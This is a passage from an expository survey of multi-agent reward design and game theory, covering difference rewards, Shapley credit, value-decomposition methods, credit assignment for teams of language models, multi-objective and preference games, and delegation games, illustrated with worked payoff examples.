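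The agents need to take turns. When both robots are at site 1, either one can raise its reward to 2 by moving to site 2 alone, but if both move at once, both get 0 and G falls from 3 to 2.

### Shapley-value shares

Difference rewards rarely add up to G. When both robots are at site 1, their rewards add up to 0, although the team has earned 3. If it takes two robots to lift a crate worth 4, removing either one loses the whole 4, so each robot's reward is 4 and the rewards add up to 8. A designer can give a program any number as a reward, but a firm that pays people out of their joint earnings needs shares that add up to those earnings.

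The Shapley value provides such shares. If the members join the team one at a time, each raises G by some amount on arrival. A member's Shapley share is the average of this amount over every possible order of arrival. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) lists three properties of these shares: they add up to the total, members who contribute equally get equal shares, and a member who never adds anything gets nothing.

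When both robots are at site 1, the first to arrive adds 3 and the other adds 0, so each gets 1.5 on average. If A moves to site 2, its share rises to 2. A's share rises by only 0.5 while G rises by 2, but both change in the same direction.

That isn't guaranteed. Suppose site 2 is worth only 1. Moving A there would raise G from 3 to 4, but A's share would fall from 1.5 to 1, so both robots stay at site 1. With the difference reward, one of them would move, because its reward would rise from 0 to 1.

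*Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* (2014) explains that Shapley shares also produce a potential game, so an equilibrium always exists, but Φ need not be G. In the last example, Φ can be 4.5 when both robots are at site 1 and 4 when they split up, even though G is higher when they split up. Shapley shares divide the whole of G, but they sometimes reward members for joining others where they add nothing to G.

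Paying people is also difficult because they have their own costs. *Compensation Design* (2026) studies payments limited by a budget when the costs of taking part are private, and finds that Shapley sharing may then have no pure-strategy equilibrium.

### Aligned members can still settle for less

Difference rewards make the best joint action an equilibrium, but worse joint actions can be equilibria too. In Hi-Lo, removing either player's choice leaves no match and no payoff, so each player's difference reward equals G and Lo-Lo is still an equilibrium. In Tumer and Wolpert's geometric description, no agent at an equilibrium can raise G by moving along its own axis, but there may be a higher point that the agents can reach only by moving along several axes at once.

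The robots can get stuck in the same way. Suppose site 1 is again worth 3 and site 2 is worth 2, but B can't reach site 2 and can reach site 3, which is worth 1. If A is at site 1 and B is at site 3, G is 4. The best arrangement is A at site 2 and B at site 1, which is worth 5. But if A moves alone, G falls to 2 + 1 = 3, and if B moves alone, both are at site 1 and G is also 3. So each robot is already doing the best it can for the team, given what the other is doing.

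Shapley shares happen to solve this problem. B gets 1 at site 3 and would get 1.5 at site 1, so it moves there. This cuts A's share from 3 to 1.5, so A moves to site 2, where it gets 2. G falls to 3 when B moves and rises to 5 when A does. The tendency to crowd into an occupied site, which did harm in the previous example, helps here because it makes A move.

Engineers can try to choose a reward rule with these trade-offs in mind. In the second part of *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (2018), an agent's reward for choosing a resource is

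v · f(k),

where v is the value of the resource, k is the number of agents that chose it and f is up to the designer. For sites where extra visits add nothing, f(2) is 0 with difference rewards and ½ with Shapley shares. Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden (2018), in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, judge a rule by its price of anarchy, which is the value of G at the worst equilibrium as a fraction of the best possible G, taking the worst case over a whole class of problems. They show how to find the best rule by linear programming, a standard method that computers can carry out quickly.

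Such a rule has to compromise because no value of f(2) works for both robot problems. In the problem with sites worth 3 and 1, a robot leaves the crowded site only if 3f(2) is less than 1. In the problem where B has to push A out, B moves in only if 3f(2) is more than 1. Difference rewards can leave the robots with 4/5 of the best total in the second problem, and Shapley shares can leave them with 3/4 of it in the first.

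The Hi-Lo problem therefore remains even when a designer has removed every conflict of interest. Rewarding each member for doing their part in the best joint action would solve it, but the designer would first have to know what that action is, and in most applications nobody knows this when the work begins.

### Learning the division

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns to favour those that lead to higher rewards. One group of methods for several agents learns the team's value and how to divide it among the agents at the same time. During training, the method uses every agent's action and the team's reward. For each agent, it learns a function Qᵢ that scores each of that agent's actions given what the agent can observe. It also learns to combine these scores into Q_tot, a prediction of the team's total reward. After training, each agent picks the action with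 the highest Qᵢ.

The division succeeds if the agents' separate choices together maximize Q_tot and Q_tot is highest for the best joint action. Unlike a difference reward, Qᵢ doesn't depend on the other agents' simultaneous actions. Apart from ties, each agent has only one best action, so the team has no equilibrium to select after training, and the difficulty is in learning the right functions.

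An early method called value decomposition networks (VDN) uses a plain sum:

Q_tot = Q₁ + … + Qₙ.

*QMIX* (2018) allows Q_tot to be any function of the Qᵢ that never falls when one of them rises (the monotone form). In both methods, the agents' individual best actions always maximise Q_tot. The monotone form covers more cases than the sum. For example, suppose a door opens only when two agents both push, so the payoff is 1 if both push and 0 otherwise. A product of the agents' values can fit all four payoffs, but a sum cannot.

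*QMIX* also states that the monotone form can't represent a team value if one agent's best action depends on what another does at the same time. It therefore can't represent even the two robots' team value, since A should go wherever B doesn't. A standard test uses the following table of team payoffs, printed in *QR-MIX* (2020).

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | −12 | −12 |
| B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
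| C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The best joint action is A-A. If the other agent picks A, A is the best choice, giving 12 while B and C give −12. If the other agent picks B or C, A is the worst choice, giving −12 while B and C give 0. A monotone function requires each agent to rank its actions the same way whatever the other does, so no such function fits the table.

What a method learns instead depends on how often the agents try each action. If they try all three equally often, every action earns −4 on average, which is (12 − 12 − 12)/3 for A and (−12 + 0 + 0)/3 for each of the others. The sum that fits the table with the smallest squared error is then −4 in every cell, so no action scores higher than another. A scores higher only if the agents try it more than a third of the time.

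*QR-MIX* concludes that neither VDN nor QMIX can learn the best joint action here. This is too strong for QMIX's monotone form. If the agents try every joint action equally often, the best monotone fit gives A-A its correct value of 12 and every other joint action −6, so the agents would choose correctly despite the errors. But if each agent tries A only a fifth of the time, the best fit ranks A last for both agents and values A-A at about −9.3. The agents then settle on B or C and get 0. Because they now try A even less, they are unlikely to correct the mistake.

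*QTRAN* (2019) compared methods on 310 random games with three actions per player. VDN and QMIX failed to find the best joint action in more than half of the games that don't fit the monotone form, while QTRAN found it in all 310. QTRAN's individual values must identify the best joint action, but they don't have to add up to the correct totals for other joint actions. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) reported that QTRAN and a method with no monotone constraint both recovered the table above, while QMIX and a later method, QPLEX, did not.

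For any payoff table with a single best joint action, giving each member a payoff for doing their part in that action produces suitable individual values. These methods try to learn such values without being given the best joint action.

### Training teams of language models

Developers now train groups of language models on tasks with one result for the whole team, such as a correct answer or a program that passes its tests. The simplest method gives every model the team's score. This method has the noise problem that Wolpert and Tumer described, and a model may also learn bad habits because its teammates' good work raised the score.

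*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of assigning credit among copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. The agents searched software documentation for pairs of contradictory passages, and the team's answer was every pair that any agent reported. The table shows the credits for one run, in which each true pair adds 0.25 to the score and each false one subtracts 0.0625. The last column applies the difference reward to the same run.

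| Agent's report | Own score | Team score | Shapley share | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: two true pairs | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.250 |
| Agent 2: one of the same true pairs and one false pair | 0.188 | 0.250 | 0.063 | −0.063 |
| Agent 3: three false pairs | −0.188 | 0.250 | −0.188 | −0.188 |

With the team score, agent 3 gets as much for three mistakes as agent 1 gets for two discoveries. Shapley credit halves the incentive to copy, because agents who report the same pair split the credit for it. He and colleagues write that this removes the incentive, but agent 2 still gets 0.125 for repeating a pair that adds nothing to the team's score. Under the difference reward, agent 2 gets nothing for the repetition, but agent 1 also gets nothing for that pair, although the team needed one of them to report it.

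During training, He and colleagues mixed Shapley shares with some of the team score and passed part of each positive share to agents whose messages the work cited. They scored the teams by F1, which combines the fraction of reports that are true (precision) with the fraction of planted contradictions the team finds (recall).

| Teams of four | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.3% | 6.2% | 10.5% |
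| Trained on own success | 12.2% | 5.5% | 7.7% |
| Trained on team score | 15.3% | 8.3% | 10.9% |
| Trained on Shapley credit | 58.4% | 9.2% | 15.9% |

Training on the team score taught the agents to report more pairs and halved their precision. Shapley credit did better on every measure, but these teams still missed over 90% of the contradictions. In teams of eight, Shapley credit raised F1 only from 19.5% to 20.1%, although precision rose from 33.9% to 49.7%.

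When reports are simply pooled, it is easy to remove one at a time, but credit is harder to assign when agents work in sequence, because later agents read what earlier ones wrote. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents a method called SHARP for teams in which a planner assigns tasks to workers. A worker's credit is the team's result minus the result with that worker masked out. The paper describes this credit as Shapley-based, but it is a difference reward. Masking a worker leaves the other agents and their interactions in place. If a second worker has already repeated the first one's finding, masking the first may change nothing, in which case the first gets no credit for a finding the team needed. The proof for the robots doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the other agents' actions don't depend on the action removed.

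SHARP averaged 32.56 on four question-answering benchmarks. MATPO, the strongest competing method that gave all its agents the same reward, averaged 30.81, and a single trained agent averaged 27.89. SHARP also rewarded correct tool use, so its credit rule may not account for all of the 1.75-point gain over MATPO.

A method can avoid the problem by rerunning the later agents. C3, from Chen, Sun and colleagues' *The Trace Is the State* (2026), goes back to the point where an agent wrote a message, substitutes alternative messages from the same agent, and lets the rest of the team finish the task each time. An alternative's credit is its average result minus the average for the other alternatives. This is close to the aristocrat utility, except that the later agents can respond to the change. C3 is exact apart from sampling error if the agents' behavior depends only on the recorded text.

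Deleting a message instead of substituting another also makes credits at different points hard to compare. Chen and colleagues show that replacing a message with an empty one, as *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) does, shifts the credit of all the alternatives at that point by the same amount, without changing their order.

Chen and colleagues tested C3 on a team of two agents, in which one wrote a plan and the other solved a mathematics problem. With four runs per message, C3's ranking of alternative messages had a correlation of 0.69 with a ranking based on 16 fresh runs. The correlation between two rankings based on 16 runs each was only slightly higher, at 0.73. For a model trained to predict the results, the correlation was 0.29. Teams trained with C3 solved 82.8% of the problems in the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 74.5% for teams trained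 on a shared score. On the easier GSM8K benchmark, both kinds of team solved 93.4%.

C3's rankings became less reliable in longer chains. Chen and colleagues split the runs in half and compared the rankings of the first agent's messages from each half. The correlation was 0.64 in a two-agent chain and 0.01 in a ten-agent chain, mainly because the first agent's choice of message had little effect on the final result in the longer chain.

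Running the team again also means scoring more results. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by fitting a model that predicts the team's reward as a sum of one term per agent. It then uses the model to estimate how the team would have scored if an agent had acted differently and the later agents had responded. The sum has the same weakness as in VDN. In a game that pays 1 if two agents pick numbers that are both odd or both even and −1 otherwise, COSAC with the plain sum learned more slowly than agents that shared a reward. With added terms for pairs of actions, it learned faster than they did.

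In one test, teams of four very small models answered ten science questions. When the reward depended on the agents agreeing on the correct answer, COSAC reduced the average shortfall from a perfect reward during training by 17% compared with a shared reward. On ten programming tasks the reduction was 61%, but a single task accounted for 81% of the improvement in average reward, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). Both methods ended with the same reward in 22 of the 30 pairs of programming runs, and COSAC's advantage on these tasks was mainly that the teams learned faster.

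Deshmukh and colleagues also found that C3 did worse than a shared reward, the reverse of what Chen and colleagues had found. Their simulations limited the number of results each method could score, and C3 used much of its allowance on re-runs, which left fewer updates. The value of individual credit in these simulations also depended on the size of the team. With two agents, a shared reward did slightly better than COSAC, with an average shortfall of 0.116 compared with 0.125. With ten agents, COSAC did better, with a shortfall of 0.102 compared with 0.125 for the shared reward.

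## Replacing several objectives with a game

The methods in the previous section divide one team objective among several agents. Designers also face the opposite problem when they have one system to direct and several objectives they can't easily combine. They can keep the objectives as a list of scores and let one decision-maker trade them off. Or they can treat each objective as a player with its own payoff and take the equilibrium of the resulting game as the answer.

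### One controller and several scores

In the multi-objective formulation, a single controller chooses the whole joint action a and gets a vector payoff

p(a) = (p₁(a), …, p_d(a)),

with one number for each of d objectives. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The options that nothing dominates form the Pareto set. To choose among them, the controller needs a scalarisation, which is a function u that turns each vector into a single number. The most common is a weighted sum.

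*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a commuter who can take a taxi, which costs 20 and takes 10 minutes, or a train, which costs 5 and takes 30. Neither dominates the other. If the commuter uses a weighted sum of cost and time, the taxi is better when a minute is worth more than 0.75, because it costs 15 more and saves 20 minutes.

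If the weights are known, the controller can combine the scores at the start and solve a problem with one objective. But the weights may depend on prices that change during planning, or the user may be unable to state them, like a patient weighing the chance of a cure against side effects. In such cases, Rădulescu and colleagues recommend computing a coverage set, which includes a best option for every utility function the user might have. The user can then choose from this set later.

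### Three readings of one table

Suppose a city has two neighbouring sets of traffic lights. Each can hold cars back to spare the other junction (C) or push them through (D), and the scores for traffic flow at the two junctions are those of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The third column combines the two scores, with weight v on the first and 1 − v on the second, and the last column adds them.

| Joint action | Scores | Weighted score | Sum |
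|---|---|---|---|
| C-C | 2, 2 | 2 | 4 |
| C-D | 0, 3 | 3 − 3v | 3 |
| D-C | 3, 0 | 3v | 3 |
| D-D | 1, 1 | 1 | 2 |

If one engineer controls both sets of lights, this is a multi-objective problem. C-C is the best choice when the weight v is between 1/3 and 2/3, because it beats C-D above 1/3 and D-C below 2/3. Outside that range, the engineer favours one junction at the other's expense. No weight makes D-D the best choice, because C-C always scores 1 more.

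If each junction has its own operator who cares only about the score there, the table is an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, and D-D is its only equilibrium.

In the third case the two operators remain, but the city rewards each with the sum. Switching from D to C then adds 1 to an operator's reward whatever the other does, so C is dominant. In this table, the operators would also match the engineer if they shared any other weighted score. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0, players who share the average can get stuck at D-D.

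The right formulation therefore depends on who controls which action. Treating the engineer's two scores as players would lead to D-D, the only joint action that is worse than another on both scores. Treating two independent operators as one controller would wrongly predict cooperation that neither has a reason to provide.

A weighted sum can also miss options in the Pareto set. If a lone defector scored 5 instead of 3, C-C would still be undominated, but no v would make it maximise the weighted sum, because v would have to be both below 2/5 and above 3/5. An engineer who wants a balanced result needs another scalarisation, such as the lower of the two scores. This does not require a game, because the engineer still sets both lights.

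### When the people served have different beliefs

The entries of a vector payoff can represent the interests of different people, but the controller normally calculates the expected value of every entry using the same probabilities. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) studies what happens when the people disagree about those probabilities.

Two players jointly build a machine. Each has a utility function and their own beliefs about how the world works. They need a policy, which is a rule for what the machine should do after each possible series of observations. Critch calls a policy Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for both players, when each judges by their own beliefs. He proves that a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if it maximises

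w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

for some weights that are not negative and add up to 1. E₁ is the expected value according to the first player's beliefs, and E₂ is the expected value according to the second's.

This looks like Harsanyi's weighted sum, but the weights change as the machine learns. Suppose the machine will observe o before it acts, and player j gives o a probability of Pⱼ(o). The part of the total that depends on what the machine does after seeing o is

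w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂ | o].

The machine can plan separately for each observation, so it has to maximise this part for each o. The players' weights after o are therefore in the ratio w₁P₁(o) to w₂P₂(o). Rescaling them to add up to 1 gives the recursion

new wⱼ = wⱼPⱼ(o) / (w₁P₁(o) + w₂P₂(o)),

which the machine applies again after each observation, using the probability that each player gave it in light of the earlier ones. This is the arithmetic of Bayes' rule, but the weights measure priority and not belief.

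For example, suppose Ann and Bob own a machine that picks one basket of fruit on each of two days and gives the whole basket to one of them. Every basket is worth 1 to whoever gets it. The machine sees whether the morning is wet or dry before it decides who gets the basket. Ann thinks each morning has a 0.8 chance of being wet, and Bob thinks the chance is 0.4. The first morning doesn't change either's view of the second. Their weights start at ½ each.

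| Weather so far | Ann's weight | Bob's weight | That day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| wet | 0.67 | 0.33 | Ann |
| dry | 0.25 | 0.75 | Bob |
| wet, wet | 0.80 | 0.20 | Ann |
| wet, dry | 0.40 | 0.60 | Bob |
| dry, wet | 0.40 | 0.60 | Bob |
| dry, dry | 0.10 | 0.90 | Bob |

The weights start equal, and a wet first morning changes their ratio to 0.8 to 0.4, or two to one in Ann's favour. If the second morning is dry, Ann's weight of 2 is multiplied by 0.2 and Bob's weight of 1 by 0.6, which puts Bob ahead by 0.6 to 0.4.

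Under this policy Ann expects 0.8 baskets on the first day and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 on the second, for a total of 1.44. Bob expects 0.6 and then 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, which also makes 1.44. Both prefer this to taking one basket each. A machine that added their utilities with fixed, equal weights would rate the two plans equally, because both plans hand out the same number of baskets.

Ann and Bob together expect 2.88 baskets, although there are only two. In effect, the machine settles a bet between them, and their agreement is spurious in Mongin's sense. Critch's theorem shows that a Pareto optimal machine must settle such bets, but it doesn't show that the players are wise to want such a machine. After two dry mornings, Ann has only a tenth of the weight and a strong reason to back out. If she had been certain of wet weather, she would have permanently lost all influence after a single dry morning.

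Critch also assumes that the players know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If they agree, the two probabilities cancel out of the recursion, and the weights stay fixed as in Harsanyi's theorem. Either way, the machine is the only controller once it is running, so its problem isn't a game. The players might play a game beforehand, when they bargain over the starting weights.

### Averaging before or after scalarising

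When results are uncertain, someone who uses a non-linear scalarisation also has to decide whether to apply it to each result or to the average result. Röpke, Roijers and colleagues (2021), in *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs*, give the example of an athlete who shares a gym with another person and wants to balance fitness and strength, and so multiplies the two. If the other person is on the treadmill, running gives the athlete (4, 1) and lifting weights gives (1, 4), each worth 4. If the athlete does each half the time, the average benefit is (2.5, 2.5), which is worth 6.25. But if the athlete multiplies fitness and strength for each session before averaging, mixing is worth 4.

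The hat example depended on the same choice, since the coin toss was valuable only when the group multiplied expected utilities. With a weighted sum, it makes no difference whether the group takes expectations before or after combining utilities.

Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020), in *A Utility-Based Analysis of Equilibria in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games*, showed that the order can determine whether a game has an equilibrium. In the smaller version of their example, each cell contains two scores, x and y, and both players receive both.

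| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| L | (4, 0) | (2, 2) |
| R | (2, 2) | (0, 4) |

The row player values the scores x and y at x² + y² and so prefers lopsided results. The column player values them at xy and prefers balanced ones.

If the players apply these functions to each result, the row player gets 16 and the column player gets 0 when they match, and they get 8 and 4 when they don't. This is an ordinary game in which the row player wants to match and the column player wants not to. In its only equilibrium, each player chooses L with probability 1/2.

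Now suppose the players care about their average scores over many rounds. When both choose L half the time, the average is (2, 2), which is worth 8 to the row player. Always choosing L would change the average to (3, 1), which is worth 10. The column player would then restore the balance by always choosing R. Because the column player can always restore the balance and the row player can always upset it, there is no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies. Scalarising each cell in advance would produce an equilibrium that these players would not keep to.

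Röpke, Roijers and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists under the average-first rule if every player's utility function is continuous and quasiconcave. A utility function is quasiconcave if a blend of two results is never worse than the worse of the two. The row player's function is not quasiconcave, since (4, 0) and (0, 4) are worth 16 each but their average, (2, 2), is worth only 8.

### Converting games with several objectives

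*Bridging the Gap Between Single and Multi Objective Games* (Röpke, Groenland and colleagues, 2023) shows that the average-first version is equivalent to an ordinary continuous game, in which each player picks an action from a continuous range, as a firm does when it sets a price.

The conversion treats every mixture of actions as an action. In the game above, let the row player choose L with probability p and the column player choose L with probability q. The average scores are then x = 2(p + q) and y = 4 − 2(p + q). Substituting these into x² + y² and xy gives each player a single payoff for every p and q, instead of a vector. This works for any finite game with vector payoffs if the players' utility functions are continuous.

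Röpke, Groenland and colleagues also prove the converse for continuous games in which each player's range of choices is closed, bounded and convex (containing every point between any two of its members). Suppose two players each choose a number between −1 and 1. The first gets 2xy² − x² − y, where x is their own number and y is the other player's, and the second gets the negative of this. To convert the game, we give each player two actions, one for each end of the range, and use the probability of choosing the top end to represent a number in the range. The vector payoff lists these probabilities. Each player's utility function converts them back into x and y and applies the original formula. A learning method for games with vector payoffs came close to the equilibrium, x ≈ 0.40 and y ≈ 0.63, after about 100 rounds.

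Converting a game in either direction preserves its equilibria. Every continuous game has an equilibrium if players can randomise over their choices, so every finite game with vector payoffs and continuous utility functions has one if players can randomise over which mixture to commit to. In the game of balanced and lopsided scores, the row player can toss a coin once to decide whether to always choose L or always choose R, while the column player chooses L half the time throughout. The row player gets 10, the column player gets 3 on average, and neither could do better by changing plans.

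The conversion keeps the same players, so it doesn't turn objectives into players. A problem with one controller and five objectives becomes a problem with one controller and a continuous range of choices. In the other direction, the "objectives" are the players' probabilities, which no one needs to value for their own sake. The theorem lets researchers use the methods of one field in the other, but it gives no reason to think that a conflict between objectives is a conflict between agents.

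### Objectives as players

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) turn objectives into players in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*. In economics, a common-agency game has one agent who acts for several principals, each of whom offers the agent incentives to do what that principal wants. Here the agent is an already trained language model, and the principals are objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

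The game takes place every time the model is about to write a token, which is a word or part of a word. The model has a base probability for each of the 50 most likely tokens. For each objective j, a separate reward model gives token i a score qᵢʲ, and the user gives the whole objective a weight wʲ. Player j then offers an incentive yᵢʲ for each token, which can be anything from 0 to wʲqᵢʲ. If Yᵢ is the total that all players offer for token i, the model's new probability for that token is proportional to

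(base probability of i) · exp(Yᵢ/τ),

where a larger τ keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. Player j's payoff is

Σᵢ πᵢ(wʲqᵢʲ − yᵢʲ),

where πᵢ is the new probability. Each player therefore gains when the model writes tokens that score well on its objective, but loses whatever it offered for them.

Suppose two objectives both give token A a weighted score of 4 and token B a score of 0. The base model chooses each token half the time, and τ is 1. If both players offered the full 4, the model would almost always write A. But each player keeps more of its payoff by offering less, and it still benefits from the other's offer. At equilibrium each offers about 0.465, and the model writes A 72% of the time.

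Chen and colleagues prove that the game has only one set of equilibrium probabilities. They also present a theorem under which these probabilities maximise

Σᵢ πᵢQᵢ − Jτ·KL(π‖π₀) − J·c(π).

Here Qᵢ is the weighted sum of token i's scores, J is the number of objectives and π₀ is the base model's distribution. The KL term penalises any departure from the base model, and c(π) penalises making any token much rarer than it was. So the equilibrium would be what a single controller would choose by maximising the weighted sum minus the two penalties.

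The formula agrees with the game as Chen and colleagues define it when there is only one objective, but it is not exact in general. In the example with two identical objectives, the formula is highest when the model writes A 69% of the time, while the game's result is 72%. In either case, the user still has to choose the weights, which set both how much each token is worth to a player and the most that player can offer.

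In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues used the game to balance helpfulness and harmlessness in Alpaca-7B, an older open model, on 1,000 test prompts. They compared it with three methods that combine objectives according to the user's weights. One of these, GenARM, adds up the reward models' weighted signals. Hypervolume measures the range and quality of the trade-offs a method can reach, and the mean inner product measures how well the results match the user's weights.

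| Method | Hypervolume | Mean inner product |
|---|---|---|
| MOD | 114.05 | 0.513 |
| GenARM | 110.66 | 0.506 |
| PARM | 102.64 | 0.502 |
| Common-agency game | 261.26 | 0.795 |

The paper describes these as improvements of more than 200% and 150%, but the game's scores are about 2.3 and 1.5 times the best alternative's, so the improvements are 129% and 55%. With the larger Alpaca-65B, the game's hypervolume was 36% higher than GenARM's. With helpfulness, harmlessness and humour as three objectives and a different base model, the gain almost disappeared, with hypervolume rising only from 7.17 to 7.26 and the mean inner product from 0.684 to 0.723.

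The two-objective results are strong, but they don't show that the strategic part of the method produces them. If the equilibrium is close to a weighted sum with two extra penalties, the natural comparison is a weighted sum with the same penalties and no players. None of the three alternatives uses such a sum.

### Games between answers

The case for using a game is stronger when no single score could represent what people want. Developers often train language models on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. The usual method fits a reward to each answer, so that people tend to prefer answers with higher rewards, and then trains the model to produce answers with high rewards. But suppose three people rank three answers as follows.

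| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Bob | B | C | A |
| Cara | C | A | B |

Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward can agree with the majority in every comparison, because it would have to be higher for A than for B, for B than for C, and for C than for A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences violate transitivity, one of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. The usual method gives all three answers the same reward and so predicts an even split in every comparison, although the real split is two to one.

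*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that use a preference game instead. Two policies each answer the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the probability that a person prefers its answer. With these three people, the row policy's payoffs are as follows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| C | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

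The column policy gets 1 minus the row policy's payoff. A policy that always gives answer A loses two times out of three to one that always gives C. The only equilibrium is for both policies to give each answer a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. Such a policy wins half the time against any opponent. More generally, an equilibrium policy in a preference game wins at least half the time against every alternative, and defining it doesn't require a reward. In practice, developers usually also penalise both policies for moving away from a reference model, which makes the equilibrium unique under mild conditions.

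An earlier method trains the policy against a fixed opponent, so its result depends on that opponent. Against a policy that always gives A, the best reply is to always give C, but C loses to B. Letting both policies adapt removes this dependence.

The players in this game are two versions of one model. They have no interests of their own, and the game only serves to define a good policy. That definition depends on how many people prefer one answer to another and ignores how strongly they feel. If 51% of people slightly prefer one answer and the other 49% find it intolerable, the equilibrium without a penalty is always to give the majority's answer. Using this definition is a substantive choice about how to combine people's interests, even though nobody has to state any weights.

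Cai and colleagues distinguish these games from ones in which the people themselves are the players. If several groups know that a developer will combine their judgments, each may exaggerate its preferences to move the model toward them. Treating the groups as players accounts for this, unlike a weighted sum of their reports, because each group really does control what it reports.

### What the extra players cost

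Objectives aren't strategic agents, so turning them into players can introduce conflicts that the original problem didn't have. In the common-agency game with two identical objectives, for example, the user could replace both with one objective that has twice the weight. The single player would offer about 1.67 for token A, and the model would write it 84% of the time instead of 72%. The total payoff would rise from about 5.07 to 5.33. The user cares about the same thing in both cases, but with two players, each leaves part of the payment to the other. Two people sharing a bill might do this, but it is hard to see why combining two copies of one score should involve it. A weighted sum would give the same result however the user divided the objective.

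A game may also have several equilibria, some bad for everyone. Another game from Rădulescu and colleagues, with vector payoffs and the same two utility functions as before, has three equilibria in which neither player randomises.

| Equilibrium | Scores | Row player's value | Column player's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-L | (4, 1) | 17 | 4 |
| M-M | (3, 2) | 13 | 6 |
| R-R | (1, 3) | 10 | 3 |

R-R is worse for both players than either of the others, yet neither player can improve on it alone. A controller who chose for both would never pick it. R-R is a risk the theorist should know about when there really are two choosers, but when there is only one, it is an error introduced by modelling the problem as a game.

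A game usually doesn't remove the need for weights either. In *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives*, Lin, He and colleagues (2025) study Pareto-Nash equilibria, which are defined without weights. At such an equilibrium, no player can do better on one of its own objectives by changing only its own policy, unless it does worse on another. Lin and colleagues prove that, in finite games that unfold over several steps, these equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria that result from giving each player some set of positive weights on its objectives. A theorist who doesn't choose weights is therefore left with all of these equilibria.

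"Pareto" here refers to each player's own objectives, not to the group. If every player has one objective, a Pareto-Nash equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. D-D in the Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore a Pareto-Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer C-C.

Adding players is easiest to justify when someone the controller doesn't command can choose an action, decide what to report, or leave. Preference games are justified instead by majority cycles, which leave no reward to maximise. If neither justification applies, uncertainty about the weights is a reason to compute a coverage set or ask the user, because turning the objectives into players doesn't provide the missing information.

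### Several principals with an agent each

Many real cases involve several people and several machines. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies games in which each principal has one agent that acts on their behalf. The agents choose the joint action, and both the principals and the agents have preferences about the outcome. In the common-agency game, by contrast, all the principals share one agent.

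Sourbut, Hammond and Wood measure failure by the principals' welfare regret, which is how far the principals' total utility falls short of the best possible total. They prove that three kinds of failure together limit how large this regret can be:

- poor cooperation, meaning that the agents fall short of the best total by their own standards;
- misalignment, meaning that an agent's preferences differ from those of its principal;
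- miscalibration, meaning that the agents' idea of a good joint result gives the principals different relative weights from the ones in the principals' total.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how each can do harm without the others. The principals' best total is 4, from C-C. If each agent has exactly its principal's payoffs but the two choose separately, they reach D-D, for a total of 2. The regret is 2, although each agent is perfectly aligned with its principal.

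Now suppose the agents cooperate fully but dislike the effort of C, so both like D-D best. They will choose D-D together, and the regret is again 2. This time the cause is misalignment, since the agents have done as well as possible by their own standards.

To illustrate miscalibration, suppose the agents cooperate and each ranks outcomes and lotteries as its principal does, but the row player's agent has payoffs three times as large. As in the first section, the agents' total payoff is then highest when only the row player's side defects, so the agents choose that outcome. The row player gets 3 and the column player gets 0, even though the column player's agent is faithful and cooperates well. The regret is 1.

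Sourbut, Hammond and Wood found that cooperation and alignment guarantee only a Pareto optimal result, though they had expected the two to be enough. The lopsided outcome in the last example is Pareto optimal, because any change would hurt the row player. Calibration would not matter if the principals all wanted the same thing, since the same outcome would be best for all of them.

To compare preferences, the method first puts each utility function into a standard form by subtracting a constant and dividing by the function's overall size, so that two functions with the same preferences become identical. The distance between the standard forms of a principal and an agent measures misalignment, and the ratio of the functions' original sizes is used to measure calibration. The analyst must still decide how much each principal's utility counts in the total, which is Harsanyi's problem of choosing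 weights. Using the measures also requires knowing the utility functions, and developers rarely know them for people or trained models, though the work includes early methods for estimating them from limited data. The basic theory assumes that principals take no actions themselves and that the numbers of principals and agents stay fixed.

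## How to test whether a group chooses as one agent

Hi-Lo provides the best argument for team reasoning, but it is a poor test of whether people reason as teams. Almost everyone picks Hi, as team reasoning predicts. But as Gold and Colman explain, limited-depth reasoning, social projection, Stackelberg reasoning and virtual bargaining also lead to Hi.

In a useful game, the theories must predict different choices, and it must be clear what a team would want. Karpus and Gold point out that any experiment on team reasoning tests three assumptions at once: that the players reason as a team, that people tend to do so in that situation, and that the experimenter has identified the team's goal correctly. If the players don't choose as predicted, a supporter of the theory can always blame one of the last two assumptions.

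Experimenters have tried two kinds of game. In one, the best joint action isn't an equilibrium, so a player who wants only money has a reason to abandon it. In the other, players gain only by matching, but a team and a level-1 player would try to match on different options.

### Giving up money for the pair

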